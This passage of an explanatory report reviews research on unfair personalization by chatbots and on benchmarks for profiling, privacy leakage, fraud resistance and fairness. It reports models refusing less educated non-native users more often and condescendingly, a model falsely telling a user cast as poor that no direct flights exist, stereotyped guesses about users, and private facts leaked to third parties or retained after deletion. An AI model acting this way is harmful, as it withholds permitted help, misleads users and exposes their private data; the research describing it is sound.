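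## When personalization treats people unfairly

In the conspiracy conversations, the model adapted its answers to the reasons people gave. A chatbot can also adapt to a guess about who someone is, based on a name or a hobby, and two people may then get answers of different quality to the same request. Personalization is meant to treat people differently, so a difference alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. For example, a pregnant woman and a man who ask about ibuprofen should get different advice.

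People who call a difference unfair may have any of four standards in mind:

1. Profiles should be equally accurate for every group. If a system guesses men's ages correctly 80% of the time, it should do as well for women.
2. The service should be equally good for every group, even if the answers differ.
3. An answer should stay the same when a cue to the user's identity changes and nothing relevant to the question does. Researchers check this with a counterfactual test, for example by changing only the user's name.
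4. A system shouldn't rely on a stereotype about a group when it has evidence about the individual.

Some of the systems described earlier clearly treat users unfairly. The model that Zaman and Garimella used on ChatGPT histories recognized men much more reliably than women. When Chen and colleagues made a chatbot treat its user as poor, it gave worse service, claiming that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

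### Two chemists with the same record

Suppose Brian and Ashley each tell a chatbot that they have a chemistry degree and five years of full-time laboratory experience, and ask what they should do next. Suppose also that a fellowship is open only to women. The table compares four ways of answering, assuming that Ashley is a woman and Brian is a man.

| Answer | Same when the name changes | Equally useful to both | Free of stereotypes |
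|---|---|---|---|
| Identical advice, without the fellowship | Yes | No, Ashley misses an opportunity | Yes |
| The fellowship, mentioned only to Ashley | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fellowship, mentioned to both with "if you are a woman" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part-time jobs, suggested only to Ashley | No | No | No |

Identical advice passes the counterfactual test but is less useful to Ashley because it leaves out the fellowship. Mentioning the fellowship only to her gives her better advice but fails the test. The conditional sentence avoids this conflict, but a chatbot can't add one for every trait that might matter.

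The equal-accuracy standard has a different problem, which is that a company could meet it without helping anyone. A model can guess sex fairly well from "Brian" and "Ashley" but less well from names it has rarely seen or that both sexes use. If the company made the model ignore names, its guesses would be equally bad for everybody.

Now suppose that neither user had mentioned working hours, and that women in this field want part-time work more often than men do. A guess based on gender would be right slightly more often than one that ignored it. The rule against stereotypes allows the gender-based guess because the chatbot has no evidence about the individual, but the counterfactual test forbids it. The counterfactual test seems the better guide for career advice. Identity can reasonably change which facts an answer includes, such as who may apply for a fellowship, but not what the chatbot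 assumes a person wants or can do.

### From a hobby to a guessed identity

A cue such as a name, dialect or hobby usually does harm in two steps. The model guesses the user's identity from it, and the guess then changes the answer. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) focused on the guess. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Each simulated user said hello and then asked six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users stated their age, gender, race or class at the start. Some asked only about neutral things, such as bread, and others asked about things stereotypically associated with particular groups, such as miso soup or beer.

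Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to read the models' guesses about users, as Chen and colleagues had done. But Chen's role-played users had often revealed their traits through stereotypes, so that study couldn't isolate the effect of stereotypes. Neplenbroek's team trained its probes only on greetings that either stated a trait outright or revealed nothing.

When users didn't state their identity and discussed neutral topics, the probe classified 7.4% of Gemma's users as Asian. When they discussed stereotypically Asian topics instead, the share rose to 98.8%. For Llama, it rose from zero to 24.6%.

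Users would have had trouble noticing this. Asking a chatbot what it has guessed about you is a poor way to find out. When the researchers asked directly about the user's traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, they asked Llama for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

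Stating one's identity helped, but it did not always correct the model's guess. Gemma did worst when a user's interests didn't fit the stated identity. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe found the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39%. Llama retained stated identities best of the three models, but its probe still showed the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gender stereotypes that clashed with the stated identity also made Gemma mention the wrong gender in an extra 8 to 26% of its answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice or stories.

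Stereotypes don't explain every error. Even at the end of neutral conversations, OLMo's probe recovered the user's stated age group only 67% of the time, so the model seems to have partly lost this information.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guesses by shifting the models' activations, much as Chen and colleagues' dashboard does. When they steered towards the identity the user had stated, the models ranked that group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations despite the stereotypes, and in all conversations for many groups. When they steered too strongly, the models produced only the group's name instead of a proper answer.

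Steering could replace a wrong guess with the right one, but it mostly failed to stop the model from guessing about users who had stated nothing. When the researchers steered towards "no information" for these users, answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

A mention of K-pop isn't necessarily harmful, and the study didn't measure whether the answers got worse. But it cites earlier research in which models' recommendations of colleges and neighbourhoods were a worse match for Black users than for white users, judged by where they actually studied and lived.

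### Testing names

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the best-known counterfactual test of names, a 2024 study of six models on 66 tasks. It used names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and a language model compared the answers for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences in answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The study mostly covered English conversations and common American names. OpenAI acknowledges that many users never give a name and that other information probably affects the answers.

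OpenAI has since run a harder version of the test on newer models. A user says hello with a name such as Brian or Ashley, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates how much the answers differ between men's and women's names on more than 600 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and were about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in ordinary use.

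| Model | Estimated difference in biased answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% |

These scores show no clear progress, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.5's difference was about 11%. The 1.12% estimate for ordinary use depends on dividing that figure by ten, which is a round number. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6.

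A fixed set of prompts that exposed bias in an older model may miss bias in a newer one. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a method that keeps changing its questions and moves towards subjects where bias seems more likely, such as parental care when testing for sex bias. The method can state the user's identity or hint at it, for example with a first name.

### Dialect and education

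People can leave out their name much more easily than they can change how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested how models judge speakers of African American English when nobody mentions race. The models' explicit statements about African Americans differed from their associations with the dialect. They tended to assign its speakers less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. A model can therefore pass a bias test that mentions race and still discriminate by dialect.

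Those models are now old, but in the 2026 study *It's How You Ask*, writing style still changed a model's answers, while a name did not. This suggests that tests using only names miss a lot. It doesn't show that the same prejudice persists, because style covers much more than dialect.

A user's education can affect whether a model answers them correctly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The questions were multiple-choice, and each was preceded by a short user biography. Because each question had a correct answer, the study could measure how accurate the answers were as well as how accuracy differed between users.

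On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than without a biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's declines weren't significant, while Claude did clearly worse for less educated users. The biggest drops were for less educated non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made little difference to GPT-4's and Llama's performance, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

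Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Over all 1,817 questions, that would be about 200 refusals instead of 66. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology seemed outside their life experience in a small village, although it could answer the same question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged Claude's language condescending or mocking in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The other two models refused these users no more often than other users.

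The researchers suspect that training on human ratings contributed. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and a model may learn to withhold answers that a user seems likely to misunderstand. However, language models wrote most of the biographies, and they tend to exaggerate. Few real users would introduce themselves with a caricature of village life before asking a chemistry question. The results describe models from 2024, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

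### What a remembered background changes

Chatbot memory makes the biography less artificial, because the software can add a user's background to every request. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects 15 models, using a standard test of emotional understanding. One question describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and asks what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, whatever the user's background, because the question is about Kevin.

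The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 user profiles, one describing a user with money and useful connections, the other a user facing hardship with few resources. Nine people checked the 42 questions for any whose answers might reasonably depend on someone's background, and the researchers removed nine questions. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
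|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven of the 15 models showed a significant gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. Six favoured the advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 favoured the disadvantaged ones. But for Claude and Llama, most of the loss in performance came from having any profile at all. Claude lost about 11 points with an advantaged user's profile and only three more with a disadvantaged user's. Irrelevant information seems to have lowered these models' performance more than prejudice did, though for DeepSeek-R1 the gap between users was larger than the loss from having a profile.

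Fang and colleagues also varied age, gender, religion and ethnicity across 81 profiles. Several models did worse for Muslim, non-binary or older users, but the pattern wasn't uniform. On a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 gave women and non-binary people worse recommendations than men, while a version of Qwen3 gave them better ones, so a company can't assume that an audit of another model applies to its own. Only 33 questions remained in the test, so a few scenarios could account for much of a small gap.

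### Who gets the false alarms

When a detector wrongly flags some groups more often than others, those groups lose access to their money or accounts more often. The results for the payment and bot detectors described earlier are averages over all users, so they don't show who gets the false alarms, but the way these detectors work gives some reason for concern. The payment system tested at Coinbase did much better when it had a customer's history, which someone who has just moved to a country may not have. Katyal's bot detector may mistake newcomers for bots.

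A detector with identical error rates for two groups can still treat them unequally in another sense. Suppose a service has 900,000 established customers, 0.3% of whom are fraudsters, and 100,000 new customers, 2.3% of whom are fraudsters. In both groups, the detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of the honest customers.

| Customers | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged customers who are fraudsters |
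|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 2,430 | 17,946 | 12% |
| New | 2,070 | 1,954 | 51% |

An honest customer in either group has the same 2% chance of being flagged, but a flag is much stronger evidence of fraud when the customer is new. When two groups have different base rates of fraud, a detector with equal recall and equal false-alarm rates has unequal precision unless it makes no false alarms. To lower the precision for new customers to 12% without catching fewer fraudsters, the company would have to flag nearly 16% of honest new customers. Equal false-alarm rates seem fairer here than equal precision, because an honest person cares about their own risk of losing an account. But a reviewer who knows these figures will probably be more suspicious of new customers.

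Age prediction can also treat adults unfairly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users "known or predicted to be under 18" on subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods. An adult mistaken for a teenager can therefore get a more restricted answer about their own illness. Given the signals ChatGPT uses to predict age, it may be more likely to make this mistake with an adult who has just joined and is studying for school exams. Without published error rates, outsiders can't check whether some groups of adults have to prove their age more often than others.

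### Measuring unfairness without knowing who people are

A company can't tell whether it treats Muslims worse, for example by profiling them less accurately, unless it knows which users are Muslim. Religious belief is special-category data, which many users would rather not share. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of recommenders and counts fairness and privacy among six requirements for trust. It lists trade-offs between such requirements as an open problem.

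A counterfactual test partly avoids the dilemma because researchers can invent the users. It shows whether the answer changes with the user's name, but not how well the service works for real people, who write in their own way about their own problems.

The company could instead guess each user's group and compare the results, but wrong guesses hide part of any gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, with average scores a and b, and the company puts a share e of each in the wrong group at random. The gap it measures is

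[(1 − e)a + eb] − [(1 − e)b + ea] = (1 − 2e)(a − b).

If an audit guesses users' gender and gets 15% wrong, a true gap of ten points between men and women will look like seven. The errors may also not be random. Zaman and Garimella's model mistook some women for men because of their searches. An audit that relied on such guesses would count these women as men, so it would miss some of the people the model's stereotypes fit worst.

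Asking volunteers for their identity gives better data, but the company needs a lot of them. If about 5% of a group's honest members get a false alarm, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes roughly 7,300 honest volunteers from the group. That many are easy to find among women but hard to find in a small religious minority. The EU's recent amendment to the AI Act makes such audits legally easier, but companies still have to find enough people willing to take part.

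Correcting unfairness can require more sensitive data than measuring it. A company can measure a gap with a sample of volunteers and keep their answers away from the chatbot. But the steering method that Neplenbroek and colleagues used successfully needed each user's stated identity, so a company using it would need to know the sensitive trait for everyone it wanted to protect.

### Ignoring identity, asking, or correcting the model

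The simplest remedy is to withhold the user's identity from the model. This should work well for chatbot memory, because if the software doesn't add the user's background to a question about Kevin, that background can't affect the answer. It works less well for cues in the message itself, because removing a name leaves the dialect and the hobbies. It also harms people whose identity matters to the answer, such as a pregnant woman asking about ibuprofen.

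Asking users about a trait gives the chatbot evidence instead of a guess. It makes sense when the right response depends on the trait and the user can decline to answer, but it's a burden if the chatbot asks about everything or if the question is embarrassing to answer. Asking may also fail to remove a stereotype, since Gemma and Llama sometimes kept the stereotype after users had said who they were.

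If the model itself is corrected, users don't have to work around the problem. Fang and colleagues trained two very small models on 500 pairs of better and worse answers. The better answers were correct and acknowledged that the user's background was irrelevant. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | Correct answers on the emotional test | Gap in favour of advantaged users | Score for following instructions |
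|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.3% → 63.7% | 5.5 → −2.3 points | 59.5% → 55.4% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.1% → 60.3% | 1.7 → 0.4 points | 60.9% → 58.8% |

The gaps shrank, although Gemma's also reversed, slightly favouring disadvantaged users. Both models improved on a general knowledge test but got worse at following instructions. A model that learns to treat users' backgrounds as irrelevant may also ignore them when they matter, which the researchers didn't test.

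Retraining the model or withholding the profile makes sense for questions like the one about Kevin, where the user's identity should never matter. Asking users about their identity makes sense when it changes the whole answer, as it can with medicines. For Brian and Ashley, the chatbot only needs to add "if you are a woman" to its sentence about a fellowship, and neither of them has to reveal anything.

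## What the benchmarks measure

A company that updates its chatbot needs to check whether Brian and Ashley still get equally good advice, but it can't run a new study each time. It can repeat the check with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can also use benchmarks to compare different models on the same tasks.

### Inferring traits

The Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues labelled would make a good benchmark for attribute inference, but according to *SPARC* (2026), the researchers did not release them because they describe real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional people, and language models playing them wrote 7,823 comments in Reddit-style threads. The models were told to write in character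 without stating the characters' traits. GPT-4 suggested which traits each comment revealed, and a person checked the suggestions.

The model being tested reads all of a character's comments and guesses eight traits. GPT-4 scored highest of 18 models, with 76% of its guesses correct, about ten points below its score on the real profiles. The other models' scores fell by similar amounts, so the ranking stayed the same. SynthPAI therefore seems useful for comparing models, but less useful for estimating how much real people reveal. Real users sometimes give their age, city and income in a single post. They also write more posts, and longer ones, than SynthPAI's characters, according to *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025).

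SynthPAI keeps a label only if the trait the checker inferred matches the character's profile. This removes mistakes, but it also removes cases where the comments point to the wrong trait, as they did for some women in Zaman and Garimella's study. SynthPAI therefore can't show how often that happens.

*LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) uses phone activity instead of comments. Gemma 4, an open Google model, generated 1,600 fictional people and a 24-hour log for each, with entries such as searches, payments and opened apps. The model being tested uses the log to predict traits ranging from age and job to spending habits and worries. Nine fairly small models scored 69 to 77 out of 100 with full logs. Removing exact duplicates cut the logs by more than half, and seven of the nine models then scored higher.

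These scores are hard to interpret. An age must match exactly, but a program called E5 scores free-form answers by how similar they are in meaning to the correct answer. E5 tends to give even unrelated texts a similarity of about 0.7, so without rescaling, a poor guess at someone's hobbies could score 70. Scoring guesses made without any log would show how much the logs contribute. The smallest Gemma 4 model beat the much larger Qwen3-14B (75.1 to 73.8), perhaps because another Gemma 4 model had written the data. Alajrami and colleagues warn that their logs may match the personas more closely than real logs would.

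### Using a profile well

LaMP, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model texts from a person's past and tests it on seven kinds of task, such as tagging films or writing headlines. A headline scores well if it resembles the one the person wrote. This score measures imitation, which is useful for drafting someone's emails, but it doesn't show whether the person would have preferred a different headline.

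PersonaMem tests whether a model can keep track of a user who changes over time. The original version, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has 20 invented people, more than 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 questions. Some questions require the model to recall a fact, and others require it to notice that a preference has changed. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) added sensitive information and preferences that users only imply.

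*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, starts from more than a million real interactions on Meta's social media. To protect people's privacy, the source dataset contains artificial users, each drawn from the pooled histories of about ten real users. GPT-5.5 then generated jobs, personalities, private worries and chatbot conversations for 200 of these artificial users. The tasks include ranking posts, replying to friends and noticing that a user is about to take a train to the wrong airport.

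The best system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.4%. Systems scored 73 to 78% for following a user's instruction to show more or less of a topic, but only 8 to 13% for warning of mistakes. GPT-5.5 also relied on an expired preference in 51% of the relevant tests when it used the memory system Mem0, and in 26% when it kept its own written notes.

Part of this benchmark depends on users' hidden motivations, which GPT-5.5 guessed from their behaviour. Nobody can check these guesses because the users are artificial. Systems scored below 25% at recommending posts to suit these motivations, which could mean that the systems are weak or that some of the guesses are wrong.

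### Revealing facts in the wrong setting

Several privacy benchmarks test whether models respect contextual integrity, which means sharing information only as the norms of the setting allow. ConfAIde has four levels, from rating how sensitive a fact is to deciding what to include in a meeting summary. GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens tests agents that carry out tasks, because a model that knows a fact is private may still put it in an email. In one test case, an agent that has seen a user's calendar might tell the user's manager about a meeting to discuss a new job.

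These tests usually involve only one or two facts. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave each of ten invented people about 147 facts and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. On average, a task needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share. The rest were ambiguous and didn't count. In one failure, a model writing to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

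The violation score is the share of facts that a model ever reveals in a task where they don't belong, with five attempts at each task. Rare leaks add up under this rule. If a fact is inappropriate in 40 tasks and each message has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

GPT-5's violation score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. With one attempt at each task, its score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

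CIMemories counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, so it misses hints. To catch these, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, had a second model read each message and guess the user's health, religion or financial situation. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A colleague arranging the trip could work out that the person has diabetes, even though the assistant hasn't mentioned it.

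Even when told not to overshare, the three best models leaked traits through such hints in 16 to 25% of cases, but named the trait in less than 1%. A case counts as a leak if the second model's three guesses for any of five replies include the trait. The researchers subtract the rate for the same users without the sensitive records, so these figures exclude lucky guesses.

These benchmarks test models, but *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers created accounts for two invented personas and held about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026. The memory that users could see contained about 20% less information than the products had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five products still revealed some information. In a separate test in which Gemini wrote emails, 31.9% of the information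 leaked to the recipient. Two personas are too few to estimate rates precisely, but leaks after deletion in all five products are a serious result.

### Resisting and recognizing fraud

*Fraud-R1* (2025) has 8,564 cases based on phishing, fake job advertisements, social media and news. The fraudster's messages build credibility, create urgency and then play on emotions. The model either advises a user or plays the person receiving the messages, and its score is how often it resists the fraud. The 15 models tested had particular trouble when they played the recipient and when the fraud involved a fake job offer.

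Every case in the benchmark is fraudulent, so a model that treated everyone as a fraudster would get a perfect score but be useless to someone with a genuine job offer. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a warning would change what a victim does, which was the harder problem in the Korean study of scam calls.

*TwiBot-22* (2022) tests whether a detector can recognize bots among about a million Twitter accounts from their profiles, posts and connections. About 14% are labelled as bots, which is much closer to estimates for the real platform than the 43% in Katyal's data. However, experts labelled only 1,000 accounts, and software extended their judgements to the rest. A detector can therefore score well by copying that software's mistakes. The accounts also predate bots that write their posts with language models.

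### A worked fairness score

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) introduced FaiRLLM, a counterfactual test for recommendations that covers eight sensitive attributes, and found that ChatGPT's recommendations were unfair. The researchers made a neutral request, then repeated it with a group named. They measured how similar each group's list was to the neutral one, then compared the highest and lowest similarity scores.

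Suppose someone asks for ten films, first without mentioning a nationality and then as an American, a Brazilian and a Nigerian. If a list shares s films with the neutral list, the overlap (shared films divided by all the different films in both lists) is

J = s / (20 − s).

The table shows the results for two imaginary models.

| User | Model A: shared films | Model A: overlap | Model B: shared films | Model B: overlap |
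|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 8 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Brazilian | 6 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Nigerian | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | | 0.42 | | 0 |

Model A's gap of 0.42 suggests that its neutral list is aimed at someone more like the American than the Nigerian. A Nigerian who doesn't mention their nationality gets a list that differs a lot from the one the model would give them if they did.

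Model B has a perfect score, even though naming any nationality changes eight of its ten films. The gap also doesn't measure the quality of the lists. Model A's six new films for the Nigerian user might be excellent Nigerian films or a random selection of films about poverty, and the score would be the same. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If a model answers the neutral request twice and the two lists share only seven films, their overlap is 0.54, although nothing about the user has changed. A fair test would repeat each request many times and report the overlap for every group as well as the gap.

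*CFaiRLLM* (2024) partly addresses this problem by checking whether recommendations still fit what users actually like. It also tests combinations of attributes, such as age and gender, because a model might treat women and older people well on average but serve older women badly.

### Using a fact and withholding it

A model that uses a profile well may also reveal too much of it. CIMemories measures excessive disclosure with the violation score and useful disclosure with completeness, which is the share of necessary facts the model includes. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

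| Model | Violations (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more necessary facts than any other model tested. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced both leaks and completeness. Models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail, for example by telling a financial aid office about financial matters it didn't need to know. Similarly, *BenchPreS* found that models that followed users' preferences more closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), training a model to be more helpful can make it share private facts in unrelated tasks.

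The conflict between privacy and completeness varies across models, however, and training can reduce it. GPT-5 leaked much less than Claude Sonnet 4 with only slightly lower completeness. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), extra training reduced a small model's CIMemories violations from 33.4% to 25.4% while raising completeness from 32.6% to 35.6%. Another training method, in *It Takes Two* (2026), kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model.

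In the *InferPriv* tests, the instruction not to overshare reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's leaks from 40.8% to 25.2% and lowered completeness only from 95.1% to 94.8%. But the completeness score covers only needs that the user's records state explicitly, so it may not fall if the assistant fails to ask about a fridge that a diabetic user would have wanted. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, which would help the user and reveal much less.

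Memory can improve or worsen this balance, depending on the model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced users' full histories with written notes summarizing them, GPT-5.5's score for holding back when personalization was unwanted fell from about 75% to 71%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57% to about 70%. Gemini had been bringing up private events from the full histories, and it did so less with only the notes.

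### Invented people and borrowed judges

Data about invented people is safe to publish, but invented people may not reveal the same things as real people, as Wang and colleagues' mental health chats showed. They may also reflect the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. If every invented engineer writes like a stereotypical man, a model scores better by assuming that engineers are men, and the benchmark could favour the model that treats female engineers worst.

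To test whether their synthetic comments were realistic, Yukhymenko and colleagues showed 40 people 500 of them and 500 real Reddit comments. The participants correctly identified which were real only 51.9% of the time, judging 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be human. This is good evidence that single comments look real, but nobody judged a character's whole history, where a stereotype would be easier to notice.

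Donated data, such as the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella used, provides a stronger check because the owners can say whether a guess is right. *SocialPersona* (2026) also uses real people's social media data to test profiles. But detailed histories can reveal who someone is even without names. Pooling users, as in the data behind *PersonaMem-v3*, reduces that risk but leaves no real person who can confirm the profile. A sensible compromise is to develop methods on invented people and then have a trusted group test those methods on donated data that it keeps private.

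Once a benchmark is published, its answers can enter the training data of later models. SynthPAI has been online since 2024, so a new model with a very high score may have seen some of the labels. To avoid this, researchers can use the published software to create new fictional people, or keep some test cases secret. Jarin and colleagues gave their fictional users unusual details that a chatbot was unlikely to produce unless it had stored them.

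Models also do much of the grading. CIMemories had GPT-5 play people with three different attitudes to privacy and decide which facts were appropriate to share, then kept only the unanimous answers. This removes many debatable cases, but the three characters are still one model and can share its mistakes. CIMemories didn't release these labels, so *PrivacyAlign* made new ones with GPT-5.5, which then had the lowest violation rate, 2.6%. *PrivacyAlign* points out that this is circular, since a model should do well when it is graded against its own judgements.

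Using several models and adding human checks helps catch errors. Huang and colleagues had three models judge whether each of 660 combinations of a need and a task required the assistant to act. The models agreed on 94.5%, and people decided the other 36. This method misses errors that all three models share, so people should also check a sample of the unanimous answers.

### Harms without a good test

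Most of these benchmarks score single replies or short exchanges, so they can't measure how a personalized assistant affects someone over a year. A user might come to rely on it, hear fewer opposing views or stop telling friends about problems. *PersonaMem-v3* covers a month of activity, but its artificial users can't become lonely or change their politics because of an answer. Studies that follow real people, such as *Tailored to you*, take time, and the model's developer may have replaced it before the results are published.

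Harm to people other than the user also gets little attention. Chatbot memory can include notes about other people, but the privacy scores above count only facts about the user. A model could therefore get a perfect score on CIMemories while telling a landlord about the debts of the user's former partner.

None of these benchmarks measures inference, privacy, fraud and fairness on the same system. Wang and colleagues describe the evaluation of recommenders based on language models as highly fragmented. *PersonaMem-v3* and *InferPriv* are two months apart but have no model in common, so their results can't show whether the systems that use profiles best also leak the most through hints. Combined tests matter because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. A bank that deleted its customers' payment histories would have less to leak, but its fraud detector would miss more thefts and might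 block more honest customers.
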